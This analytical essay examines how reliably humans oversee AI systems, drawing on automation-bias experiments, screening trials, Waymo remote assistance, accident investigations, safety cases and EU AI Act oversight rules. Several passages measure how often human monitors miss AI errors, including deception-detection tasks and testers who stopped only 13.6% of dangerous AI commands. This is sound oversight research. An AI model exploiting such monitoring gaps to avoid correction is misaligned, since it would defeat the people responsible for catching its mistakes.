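Warnings and instructions seem to do little to prevent overreliance on AI. The City University readers were told to examine each film before looking at the prompts. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes a chest X-ray experiment in which clinicians followed wrong AI advice even after the researchers told them the system was unreliable.

A stricter version of the same idea requires people to record their own answer before they see the AI's. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* measured people's accuracy before and after AI feedback in a radiography experiment. Accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong, with a fall of 9.6 points among students. The overall loss is smaller than the 11.3 points in the Michigan experiment, but the two experiments differed in their participants,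 images and AI mistakes. A before-and-after comparison also can't show what the same people would have done if they had seen the AI's answer first.

Committing to an answer before seeing the AI's doesn't stop people from changing a right answer to a wrong one. In the seven studies that Campagner and colleagues analysed, every clinician committed first, and they still gave up between 9% and 36% of their right answers when the AI was wrong. Committing first should prevent readers from skipping their own search of the film because the tool has marked nothing. It also leaves a record of every disagreement, which a hospital could pass to a second reader.

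Another approach is to show people the AI's search results and evidence but not its verdict. Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment by Jain and colleagues in which people checking factual claims relied on the AI more appropriately under this condition. This seems promising because people still have to reach their own conclusion. It may work less well when the AI's selection of evidence is misleading, and Shi and colleagues want researchers to test it on questions where the model is confidently wrong.

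Sonnet offered several answers, which was meant to help people notice when the model's favourite was wrong, but this rarely worked. When the favourite was wrong and another answer on the list was right, people who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time on the deception questions and 16% on the questions about chatbot replies. The list didn't show which answer was the favourite, so people were not just deferring to a ranking. Sonnet's reasons for the wrong answers may have been more convincing than its reasons for the right ones.

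Dividing the work has better support in the reviews. In the 2024 review, only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance, too few to show a clear benefit. The 2026 review had more data and found that combinations with some division of labour did better, compared both with people alone and with whichever of the person or the AI did better alone. This is a correlation across experiments that differed in many other ways. The benefit also probably depends on whether the task can be divided cleanly. In earlier work by Xu and colleagues, summarised by Shi and colleagues, splitting a task helped with factual questions and reading but failed completely at detecting deception. The smaller questions concerned what a conversation was about, so nobody assessed whether the AI in it was behaving suspiciously.

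The last remedy is to keep the person's answer for some cases and the AI's for the rest. Shi and colleagues tried this in 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and people's answers, with several rules for choosing between the two. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the results, the average score was 0.3 points lower than that of the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

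Most of these rules kept the model's answer when it was confident, so they missed its confident mistakes. On 39 unsafe robot tasks, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times, and the rule kept that answer even though the people had been right. The problem was worst in the safety and deception datasets, where it also matters most. There, several quite different rules all missed the same 59% or so of the errors that people could have corrected, compared with only 3% or 4% in the other datasets. A company that plans to send a person only the cases on which its AI is unsure should first check how many of the AI's serious errors occur in those cases.

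### Rare errors, real stakes and months of use

A good test of any of these remedies would randomly assign people to groups and count how often they fail when the AI is wrong. If a remedy cuts that failure rate from 40% to 30%, researchers need about 360 AI errors in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and more if each person judges many cases. Collecting 360 errors takes about 7,200 cases per group if the AI is wrong 5% of the time, and 360,000 if it is wrong once in a thousand cases.

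Experimenters avoid this by planting errors, so the AI in an experiment is usually much worse than a marketable product. The prompting tool missed two thirds of the cancers, and the Michigan clinicians saw a biased model half the time. People who see many errors may become suspicious, and the experiment would then underestimate how often they would miss a rare one. However, the City University readers often didn't notice how many cancers the tool missed. Of the ten who answered questions afterwards, four thought it had missed the same share of cancers as in the earlier trial, and five thought its prompts had become more useful.

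To measure how the rarity of AI errors affects how often people miss them, researchers could give several groups the same planted errors among different numbers of correct answers, so that the AI is wrong 20% of the time for one group, 5% for another and 1% for a third. If people miss a larger share of the errors when errors are rarer, researchers could at least estimate how high that share might get in practice.

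The lack of real consequences is harder to correct for, because it could bias the results in either direction. People paid a fixed fee for an hour of online questions may hurry, while doctors who know that researchers will check every answer may take more care than they would at the end of a shift. Experimenters can make the setting more realistic, as in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, where doctors held spoken consultations with patients played by a language model. The researchers designed the study to detect diagnoses that matched the AI's wrong suggestions. Such consultations are closer to a doctor's daily work than written cases are, but the researchers deliberately chose difficult cases, and no patient's health depended on the answer.

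Most experiments are also too short to show how habits form. Shi and colleagues expected a session to last an hour, and Vaccaro and colleagues say that their averages do not show how learning or skill changes in the longer term. People could come to trust AI either more or less over time. Ten of the 57 studies reviewed in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* described clinicians relying on AI too much or a similar bias. Others found that trust collapsed after people saw the AI make a mistake, even when it was performing as well as expected.

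An experiment on habits would have to follow the same people for months and plant errors about as rarely as they occur in practice. It would also need regular sessions without the AI, so that researchers could distinguish a reader who has stopped checking the AI from one who has lost the skill to check it.

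## What systems in use and accident investigations show

Records from everyday use avoid the main weaknesses of experiments, but the AI's mistakes in these records are hard to find and count because they are rare and researchers didn't plant them.

### How much data is enough

Suppose a system has handled $n$ cases without a joint failure. If the true rate of joint failures is $p$, the chance of seeing none is $(1-p)^n$. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for $p$ gives the highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

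$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 100,000 cases without a joint failure, a company can conclude only that the rate is probably below 3 in 100,000. To support the one-in-a-million rate that Bye mentioned for nuclear process control, it would need about 3 million such cases.

Estimating how often people fail when the AI fails takes a different calculation, because only the AI's errors count. If people miss a share $h$ of $m$ AI errors, the 95% margin on either side is about $1.96\sqrt{h(1-h)/m}$. For an AI that errs once in 1,000 cases and people who miss 20% of its errors, the margins are:

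| Cases | AI errors | Margin around 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | 25 | 16 points |
| 100,000 | 100 | 8 points |
| 400,000 | 400 | 4 points |
| 1,600,000 | 1,600 | 2 points |

Even these figures assume that somebody knows which cases the AI got wrong. Of the 100 errors in 100,000 cases, the 80 that operators corrected probably appear in the records as disagreements. The other 20 look the same in the records as the nearly 100,000 cases in which the operator accepted a correct answer. If reviewers rechecked 5,000 accepted cases at random, they would expect to find one of those 20 errors. They could save time by rechecking only the cases on which a second AI disagrees with the first, but they would miss the mistakes that both AIs make.

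### Updates, habits and planted errors

Old data may describe a system that no longer exists. If a hospital handles 50,000 cases a year, its vendor updates the AI every six months, and the AI makes one error per 1,000 cases, each version makes about 25 errors before the next one replaces it. Analysts can combine data from several versions to get a narrower margin of error, but only by assuming that people are equally good at catching each version's mistakes.

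The operators also change. Stein describes habituation, in which people grow less alert over months or years of working with a reliable system, and learned carelessness, in which they discover that checking is usually a waste of time. A yearly average can hide both. If there were 50 AI errors in each half of the year, comparing the halves could distinguish a rise in the human failure rate from 10% to 30% from chance, but not a rise from 15% to 25%.

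Planting errors would produce data much faster. Airport security agencies already do something similar when they insert images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. A hospital that planted 100 wrong AI answers in 10,000 cases could estimate the human failure rate to within about eight percentage points, and could repeat the test after each update.

As in experiments, planting ten errors per 1,000 cases might make people more suspicious, because an AI that normally errs once in 1,000 cases would appear to err 11 times as often. Planting one error per 1,000 cases would affect them less, but it would take ten times as many cases to collect the same number of planted errors. Planted errors may also be easier to spot than real ones, and somebody has to make sure that a missed one never reaches a patient.

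The extra care might be valuable in itself. Stein reports that training reduces pilots' automation bias more when it includes deliberate automation failures than when pilots are only warned that failures are possible. A hospital could therefore keep planting errors as training, but the failure rate it measured would apply only while it continued to plant them.

### Breast screening in Sweden

Screening programmes can find overlooked errors more easily than most systems, because many missed cancers become apparent later. Doctors call a cancer that appears between two screening rounds, or within two years of the last one, an interval cancer. Interval cancer was the main outcome of MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial that compared screening with AI against the usual practice of having two radiologists read every mammogram.

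The researchers assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI between April 2021 and December 2022. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports final groups of 53,043 women with AI and 52,872 without. In the AI group, the AI's estimate of each woman's risk determined whether one or two radiologists read her scan, and the AI marked suspicious areas for them.

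Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, published the main outcome in January 2026:

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reported this as a 12% reduction in later cancer diagnoses. The trial doesn't establish a reduction. The confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance to treat anything up to 20% more as acceptable, so they could conclude that the AI arrangement was not meaningfully worse, though only just.

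The evidence that radiologists found more cancers at screening with AI is stronger. The published rates imply that they found about 340 with AI and 260 without, while there were 82 and 93 interval cancers respectively. Most of the rise in sensitivity from 73.8% to 80.5% therefore comes from the extra cancers found at screening. Some of those might never have caused harm, and two years of follow-up is too short to tell. AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* reports that the programme also needed 44% less of the radiologists' time.

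This is good evidence about the arrangement as a whole, and it suggests that the automation bias seen in laboratory studies doesn't have to cancel out the benefit of AI. It is much weaker evidence about the radiologists. In some of the 82 cases, the AI may have rated the scan as low-risk and a single radiologist may have cleared it. In others, the radiologist may have dismissed a cancer that the AI had marked, or the cancer may not have been visible at the time. Screening with AI also differed from screening without it in the number of readers, the risk scores and the marks on the scans, so the comparison can't separate the effects of these changes.

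To estimate the human failure rate given AI failure, researchers would need to collect all the cancers that the AI rated low-risk, including those a radiologist found, and count how many the radiologists missed. The trial was large enough to make this worthwhile. But nearly five years passed between the first woman's scan and the final result, and a hospital that buys an AI today will probably get a different version from the one tested.

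### Endoscopists without their AI

People may also get worse at working alone after they have worked with AI. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked for this in 19 experienced doctors at four Polish clinics who examine the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, the clinics introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen, and from then on they used it only on randomly chosen days.

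Budzyń and colleagues compared only the examinations without AI. In the three months before the software was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, they did so in 22.4% of 648. The estimated fall was 6 percentage points, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

If AI caused the fall, the doctors may have come to depend on the marks and searched less carefully when there were none. A clinic whose software broke down would then find adenomas in six fewer patients per hundred than before it bought the software. Other trials would also exaggerate how much AI helps if the doctors in the group without AI had already grown used to it.

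There are good reasons to doubt this explanation, and the researchers raise many of them. The study had no comparison group of clinics without AI over the same months. On 1 January 2022, Poland suspended its screening programme, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists. They carried out 1,382 diagnostic examinations in the second period, with and without AI, compared with 795 in the first. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas. The fall was also largest at the two clinics that had started with the highest rates, and unusually high rates tend to drop on their own.

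Two other figures suggest that the patients had changed. In earlier trials, such software had raised detection by about 8 percentage points on average, but doctors using it in this study found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, still fewer than before they had it. If doctors had been searching less carefully, the average number of adenomas found in patients with at least one should also have fallen, but it stayed at 1.9. The second figure is weak evidence, because the study was too small to rule out a modest fall.

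In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible. An editorial on another colonoscopy study reports the opposite result in its title, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*. Whether AI erodes clinicians' skills seems to be an open question. Researchers could settle it by introducing AI at clinics in random order and comparing the clinics that have it with those still waiting.

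### Driverless cars and their remote assistants

Waymo's driverless taxis are also hybrid systems, because a car in a confusing situation can send a question to a remote human assistant, who looks at the scene and replies.

By Waymo's count, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026 and had roughly 180 injury crashes, 82% fewer than the about 1,020 that human drivers would have had in the same areas. The company adjusts the comparison for where in each city its cars drive and for crashes that people don't report to the police.

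Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) reached a similar figure independently by another method. For *Rise of the machines*, they read the crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and judged which incidents a reasonable person would have reported. They found 68% fewer reportable crashes and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. The reduction in injury crashes is partly because nearly half of the Waymo cars that crashed were empty, so fewer people could be hurt. This can't be the main explanation, because Waymo reports an equally large reduction in crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle.

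Deaths are harder to assess. At the human rate in Teoh and colleagues' data, 271 million miles would include only about six fatal crashes, and Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough to draw conclusions.

The record also leaves out freeways. In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing freeway ramps and entered construction zones, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* reports 13 such incidents before the company suspended freeway driving and recalled about 4,000 cars.

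More incidents followed after freeway driving resumed. In November, three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, California, and another appeared to try to get around a highway patrol car that was holding back traffic. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles restricted Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* adds that the company then stopped freeway rides everywhere. Waymo said that nobody was hurt on Route 101 and no car hit anything (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

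These incidents don't contradict the 82% figure, because they caused no crashes and happened on a type of road that the figure excludes. But a driverless car among construction workers is a hazard even if it hits nobody, and a crash rate reflects that hazard only after somebody is hit.

Crash rates are even less informative about the remote assistants. If a car asked for help once every 1,000 miles (an invented figure), there would have been about 271,000 requests. Even if wrong answers had caused all 180 injury crashes, only one request in 1,500 would have led to an injury. The assistants could have given 50 wrong answers or 13,500, depending on how often a wrong answer does any damage.

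In January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up children, according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents. The car sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan to check whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. The error is on record because the bus had cameras.

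The car had correctly stopped, but the person's mistake set it moving again. Most research on automation bias studies people who accept a machine's error, so it would miss this failure, in which the car acted on a person's error. The incident is also missing from Waymo's injury figures because there was no crash. Five human-driven vehicles passed the same bus, which suggests that drivers at the scene did no better.

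Austin's school district has reported at least 19 cases of Waymo cars breaking the law around school buses, according to School Bus Fleet. Calculating a failure rate would require knowing how many stopped buses the cars encountered, how often they requested help and how often the answer was wrong. Waymo's public safety data cover miles and crashes but not requests for help.

Teoh and colleagues found that federal crash reports don't distinguish between a person steering a car remotely and one who only responds to the car's requests for help. The reports list no operator for Waymo's driverless crashes, although the company uses remote assistants. The researchers want regulators to record which role the remote person had and require every company to report its mileage. Also recording the number of requests and checking a random sample of the responses would make it possible to estimate the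 assistants' error rate directly.

### Patriot, 2003

Accident investigators can reconstruct the human part in far more detail. The Patriot air-defence system, whose crews shot down two friendly aircraft in Iraq, classified aircraft by fixed rules, without machine learning.

Britain's Ministry of Defence reported in 2004 that the system had mistaken the Tornado for a missile aimed at its radar. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They fired because they had too little time and information to reject the wrong classification. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

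Stein emphasises the organisation behind the crews, citing an analysis that traced the problem to how the military had developed the system and trained people to use it, rather than to individual mistakes. More people would not necessarily have helped, since in experiments Stein cites, teams were no better than individuals at noticing problems that the automation had failed to flag. People who felt personally accountable for the result, however, made fewer errors.

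### Tempe, 2018

The second accident did involve AI in the modern sense. One night in March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary.

According to the NTSB's 2019 report, the car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept changing its classification of her between a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each change discarded the record of her earlier movement, so the software couldn't predict that she was crossing the car's path. It also wasn't designed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. When it recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact, it held back its response for one second, a delay that Uber had added to prevent unnecessary braking. The operator had been looking at a phone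 and looked up too late.

The failure combined a silent AI error with a supervisor who wasn't watching. Uber had also disabled the car maker's emergency braking while its own system was driving and, about five months earlier, had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. Safety then depended on one person staying alert through hours in which almost nothing happened.

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash. It also criticised Uber for inadequate risk assessment and for doing too little about complacency, and it found that managers could review recordings of the operators but rarely did. Uber could have estimated a useful failure rate from those recordings before anyone died. For example, a person who looks away from the road a third of the time can't catch more than about two thirds of the errors that need an immediate response.

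Teoh and colleagues describe the accident as one of two that were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down driverless car programmes. So a single accident can end a programme long before anyone has enough data to estimate its fatal crash rate.

### Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, 2019

The automation on Flight 302, a Boeing 737 MAX, was also conventional. Its software, MCAS, followed a simple rule of pushing the nose down if a sensor showed it was too high. *Identifying Human Failure Events (HFEs) in the Context of Aviation Incidents* (Jafarli and Al-Douri, 2026) reanalysed the accident with Phoenix, a human reliability method that traces errors through the stages of gathering information, deciding and acting.

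Shortly after take-off on 10 March 2019, the left sensor failed and began to show an angle of about 75 degrees, while the right one never showed more than about 15. MCAS, which used only the left sensor, pushed the nose down, and the captain tried to raise it. The sensor fault also corrupted the captain's display and set off a noisy stall warning that continued until the crash.

The first officer then suggested cutting the electric power to the stabiliser, the part of the tail that MCAS was moving. This was the correct step, and it stopped MCAS. But the crew had not switched off the automatic throttle, and the aircraft was now flying so fast that they couldn't turn the manual wheel against the air pressure. They switched the power back on to move the stabiliser electrically, but MCAS pushed the nose down again and the aircraft crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

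The failure path began when one faulty sensor misled both the software and the pilots, as the faulty radiation monitor did in the earlier reactor example. One missed step then made a later step impossible.

Jafarli and Al-Douri divide the pilots' job into five tasks and identify eight human failure events, with 13 occurrences of seven types of crew failure. Nine of the 13 concern acting, three deciding, and one gathering information. These counts include some errors the crew could have made but didn't. The researchers also estimate probabilities, for example that high stress and poor attention raise the chance of mishandling the control column from 0.029% to 0.08%.

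The sequence is more useful than the probabilities, because those come from general tables and one accident can't confirm them. The highest probability is for turning the manual wheel, but calling this a human error is debatable when the air pressure made the wheel nearly impossible to move. Jafarli and Al-Douri leave the machine's failure modes to future work, so their model covers the pilots in detail but treats what MCAS did as given.

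The accident also shows that measurements of human performance can mislead when the test conditions are unrealistic. The NTSB reported in September 2019 that Boeing had tested how pilots responded when MCAS moved the stabiliser by mistake, but had not simulated the sensor fault that would cause it. The tests therefore left out the other alarms and conflicting displays that the fault would produce, which would cause most of the difficulty in responding.

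### Coding causes with HFACS

To compare many accidents, investigators need a common set of categories. The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), which Scott Shappell and Douglas Wiegmann developed for US military aviation, sorts causes into four levels. Unsafe acts are the errors and rule violations of the people directly involved. Below them are preconditions, such as fatigue or a confusing display, then unsafe supervision, and finally organisational influences such as budgets and culture. The three accidents might be coded like this:

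| Level | Patriot | Tempe | Flight 302 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe act | Crew fires without checking the classification | Operator looks at a phone | Crew leaves the automatic throttle on |
| Precondition | About a minute to decide | A monotonous job done alone | A noisy alarm and conflicting displays |
| Unsafe supervision | Training doesn't stress independent checks | Managers rarely review recordings | Pilots receive little training on the new model |
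| Organisational influence | A culture of trusting the system | Weak risk assessment | No natural place for Boeing's design decisions |

Coding every accident at all four levels discourages investigators from ending their analysis with the person who made the last mistake. If the same supervision problem appears in 30 accidents, a regulator has a good reason to look into it.

HFACS fits hybrid systems less well because its categories describe people and organisations. An investigator can code a misleading display as part of the operator's technological environment, but HFACS has no category for an AI that repeatedly reclassified an object it had detected. The original levels also cover only the organisation that operates the system, not an outside manufacturer, though some later versions add a level for outside influences.

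A modest extension would record what the AI did, whether the operator could have known it was wrong, and whether they would probably have made the same mistake alone. Researchers should first check that separate coders give the same answers, especially on the last question. Coders are also limited to what the original investigators looked for, so if nobody asked how often the operator had previously corrected the AI, no taxonomy can supply that information.

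### Why accident reports give no rates

Every accident caused by a joint failure includes an operator who failed to correct the AI, whether operators usually catch half of the AI's errors or 99.9% of them. Reports of these accidents therefore cannot be used on their own to estimate how often operators fail.

Bayes' rule shows what is missing. If $F$ is some factor, such as a tired operator, and $A$ is an accident, then

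$$P(A \mid F) = \frac{P(F \mid A)\,P(A)}{P(F)}$$

Accident reports give the share of accidents in which the operator was tired. To estimate how likely an accident is when the operator is tired, an analyst also needs to know how often accidents happen and how often operators are tired on shifts without an accident. If operators were tired in 40% of accidents and on 40% of ordinary shifts, the reports would not be evidence that tiredness makes an accident more likely.

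The MAX is a rare case in which investigators know of a similar failure that ended safely. Flight 302 was the second crash of its kind, after Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018. Indonesian investigators found that another crew had flown the Lion Air aircraft with the same fault the day before it crashed. With help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, that crew cut the power to the stabiliser and landed. Two of the three crews known to have faced the failure crashed.

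That gives a human failure rate of 67%, with a 95% confidence interval from 9% to 99%. The estimate may be too high, because investigators might never have noticed a crew that dealt with the problem easily. But even a 9% failure rate would have been a reason to question a safety assessment that relied on pilots to respond correctly. After the first crash, testing a few dozen crews in a simulator with the faulty sensor and all its alarms could have narrowed the interval.

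## Deciding whether the risk is acceptable: safety cases and legal duties

A hospital or regulator usually has to decide whether a hybrid system's risk is acceptable while the evidence is incomplete. It might have a list of hazards, some expert estimates of human error, a small experiment and a year of records from another site. Because these can't be averaged into one number, engineers agree in advance how much risk they will accept, then write an argument that the system stays within that limit, so that others can look for flaws in it.

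### Tolerable risk

Functional safety is the branch of engineering that deals with systems that keep equipment from harming people. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), which is identical to the international guidance ISO/IEC TR 5469, defines tolerable risk as the level that people accept in a given context, based on the current state of the art. The limit can therefore tighten if a safer way of using AI becomes common, and a miss rate that people accepted last year may no longer be tolerable.

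Measurement alone can't settle how much risk is acceptable. In the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), a record of a workshop, the engineer Missy Cummings describes safety as a social construct of agreed levels of acceptable risk. Another speaker, Aiha Nguyen, adds that power can determine how much risk is acceptable and who bears it. For example, if a hospital saves money by reading X-rays faster, its patients bear the risk of a missed fracture.

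British law adds a duty to reduce risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). In a 1949 case about a miner's death, a court said that an employer must take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. The duty applies even when the risk is already below a set limit. Britain's Health and Safety Executive suggests that a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 a year is too high to impose on members of the public, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between those figures, whoever runs the system has to show that the cost of reducing the risk further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

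### Better than what?

The hospital could set a relative limit by requiring the radiologist and the AI together to do better than the radiologist alone or better than the AI alone, or an absolute limit by requiring their miss rate to stay below a fixed value. A system can meet one of these limits and fail another, as in the knee MRI study described earlier, where clinicians using the AI did slightly better than they had alone but worse than the AI alone.

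When people already do the job, it is natural to compare the combined system with the person alone. The French railway principle known as GAMAB similarly requires a new system to be at least as good overall as the one it replaces. The Swedish screening trial also worked this way, since its researchers decided beforehand how many extra interval cancers they would accept. But the baseline can fall if doctors lose skill through using AI. A hospital that tests them without it every year will then find that the AI seems to help more and more, even if patients are no better off. The hospital should therefore measure the baseline before it introduces the AI.

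Comparing the combined system with the AI alone tests whether the person is worth having. For knee MRI, a negative result is not enough to conclude that ALARP requires removing the person, because average accuracy counts a trivial error and a dangerous one equally. The owner of a system with such a result should still have to explain what the person adds.

An absolute limit protects people when current practice is poor, but it can block an improvement. Suppose the limit is one missed serious fracture in 2,000 examinations, current practice misses one in 800, and the new system would miss one in 1,500. Rejecting the new system would leave patients worse off. A sensible rule might let the hospital use the new system for a fixed period while working towards the limit.

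### A safety case for an AI-assisted reader

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) gives the example of UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products that requires evidence and reasoning for every safety claim.

Suppose a hospital takes 40,000 emergency X-rays a year, and one radiologist reads each of them with an AI that marks suspected fractures. The hospital calls a fracture serious if it needs treatment within a day. Its top claim is that no more than 1 examination in 2,000 will end in a harmful joint failure, meaning a serious fracture that the AI misses and the radiologist doesn't report. That allows 20 a year. Five claims support it:

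| Supporting claim | Evidence | Assumption most likely to fail |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital knows the main ways a serious fracture could go unreported | STPA and a separate component-by-component analysis | Staff work the way the analysts think they do |
| At most 2% of examinations show a serious fracture | A year of the hospital's records | Next year's patients will be similar |
| The AI misses at most 10% of serious fractures | It missed 80 of 1,000 in the hospital's archive | The archive includes fractures that everyone missed at first |
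| Radiologists miss at most 25% of the serious fractures that the AI misses | With the AI, they missed 12 of those 80 when the hospital mixed them into ordinary work | Radiologists will go on searching as carefully as they did in the test |
| The hospital will notice if these figures get worse | Planted errors every month, and a new test after each update | Managers will stop using the AI if it fails |

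Multiplying the three upper limits gives the top claim: 0.02 × 0.10 × 0.25 = 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000. Multiplying is valid because the 25% is the human failure rate when the AI has failed, so it already includes any dependence between the two. The test results are better than the limits, with an AI miss rate of 8% and a human failure rate of 15%. At those rates and 2% of examinations, the hospital should expect about 10 joint failures a year.

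The fourth claim is the most likely to fail. The test of 80 images gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 8% to 25%, so it only just supports the claim even if nothing changes, and habits probably will change. In the City University mammography experiment, readers missed 61% of the cancers that the tool had missed. At that rate, the hospital would have about 39 joint failures a year, nearly twice its limit.

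A subtler problem is that the archive contains only fractures that somebody found. The fractures that both the AI and the radiologist would miss are therefore the most likely to be absent, which makes both miss rates look too low. The hospital could add patients whose fractures were found through a later CT scan or a second visit, but it would still leave out those who went elsewhere or never came back.

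The hospital could be unsafe even if the top claim were true. In Budapest in February 2024, the program detected every fracture that the radiologists missed, so by this definition there were no joint failures. Our hospital's AI finds about 736 serious fractures a year, and if radiologists overlooked or dismissed 5% of its correct marks, 37 more patients would go home untreated. The hospital therefore needs a second limit, on fractures that the AI marks correctly but radiologists overlook or dismiss.

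Another danger is that people asked to argue that their own system is safe may simply assume that it is. After a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire and crashed in 2006, killing 14 people, Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people preparing its safety case had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. Someone outside the project should try to write the case that the system is unsafe, starting with the assumptions in the right-hand column.

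### Evidence about the whole system

The National Academies study concludes that machine learning is not yet reliable enough for safety-critical work, partly because its statistical methods give too little weight to unusual situations. Training normally minimises the average error, so a model can do well overall while doing badly on unusual cases. The study favours dividing a system's intended operating conditions into scenarios and setting an error target for each based on how much harm a mistake could do. Engineers would then test the components against each scenario.

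The same approach is useful for the radiologists. Suppose 20 of the 80 fractures that the AI missed were broken hips, and the radiologists missed 8 of those 20 but only 4 of the other 60. Their average failure rate is 15%, but it is 40% for hips and 7% for the other fractures.

This also changes what ALARP requires. Of the roughly 10 joint failures expected each year, about 6.4 would be missed hip fractures and 3.2 other missed fractures. Suppose, for illustration, that a second radiologist would catch half of them and charges €15 an image. Rereading the 4,000 hip X-rays would cost €60,000 and prevent 3.2 missed hip fractures, or about €19,000 for each. Rereading the other 36,000 images would cost about €340,000 for each missed fracture prevented. At these prices, the hospital would find it hard to justify refusing a second reading of hip X-rays just because it had already met its overall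 limit.

According to the study, a system should also respond to its own uncertainty. If the AI gives a 99% chance that an image shows no fracture, that should be true 99% of the time, and the system should act differently when the chance is lower, for example by asking for another view. A separate detector should raise an alarm when an image is unlike anything in the training data or outside the conditions the AI was designed for. These detectors also make mistakes, and the study notes that testing them depends on the unfamiliar cases already known being typical of future ones, which nobody can check before the system is in use. The study therefore recommends continuing to find new kinds of case, collect data on them and retrain the model.

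The study recommends that a separate team verify the system, using its own data requirements and data, so that developers don't assess their own work. It also suggests having several teams write the requirements independently and treating agreement as a sign that they are valid. Agreement is only limited evidence, though, because separate teams can miss the same thing. In the collision-avoidance comparison, two separate analyses both left out human error. At least one team should therefore include people who do the operator's job.

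### When does a person count as a safeguard?

The hospital's safety case relies on the radiologist to catch at least three quarters of the AI's misses. In principle it can do so, since functional safety allows non-technical measures as well as automatic ones. But the Bureau of Indian Standards edition of TR 5469 warns that a human supervisor sometimes doesn't reduce risk enough and can even add to it. In its example, a self-driving car slows because of black ice, and the driver, who can't see the ice, doesn't understand why the car slowed and takes over.

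A safety case should count a person as a safeguard only if they have evidence of the AI's errors other than its own output. The tank operator who acts only on the AI's warning has no such evidence. The person also needs enough time and the authority to act. The Patriot crews had the authority to hold fire but only about a minute to work out that they should. Someone must also have tested how often the person catches the AI's mistakes under realistic conditions.

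The test result then determines how much risk reduction the safety case can credit to the person. Anthropic's paid testers stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands, so adding their approval would cut the number that got through by a factor of less than 1.2. A radiologist who catches three-quarters of the AI's misses cuts them by a factor of 4. Under IEC 61508, the main functional-safety standard, even the lowest grade of automatic safety function has to cut the risk at least tenfold. If a system needs a hundredfold reduction, most of it will have to come from safeguards other than human oversight.

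IEC 61508 ranks the options in roughly this order. Engineers should make the design itself safe if they can, then add guards and protective devices, and only then rely on information for users, such as a warning that the AI may be wrong.

### What Article 14 and the engineering guidance require

The EU's AI Act imposes a broad duty to provide human oversight of high-risk AI. Under *Article 14*, in the European Commission's online edition of the amended text, people must be able to oversee such a system effectively while it is in use. The provider has to enable them, as appropriate, to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it and "remain aware" of automation bias. For some systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other features, two competent people have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. But the article sets no minimum for how many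 of the AI's errors the overseer has to catch.

As of December 2026, the duty doesn't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Software that reads X-rays would normally be in the second group because it is a medical device. An AI system already on the market when the rules for it take effect is exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities have to comply by August 2030. For civil aviation, the Commission instead has to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes aviation rules.

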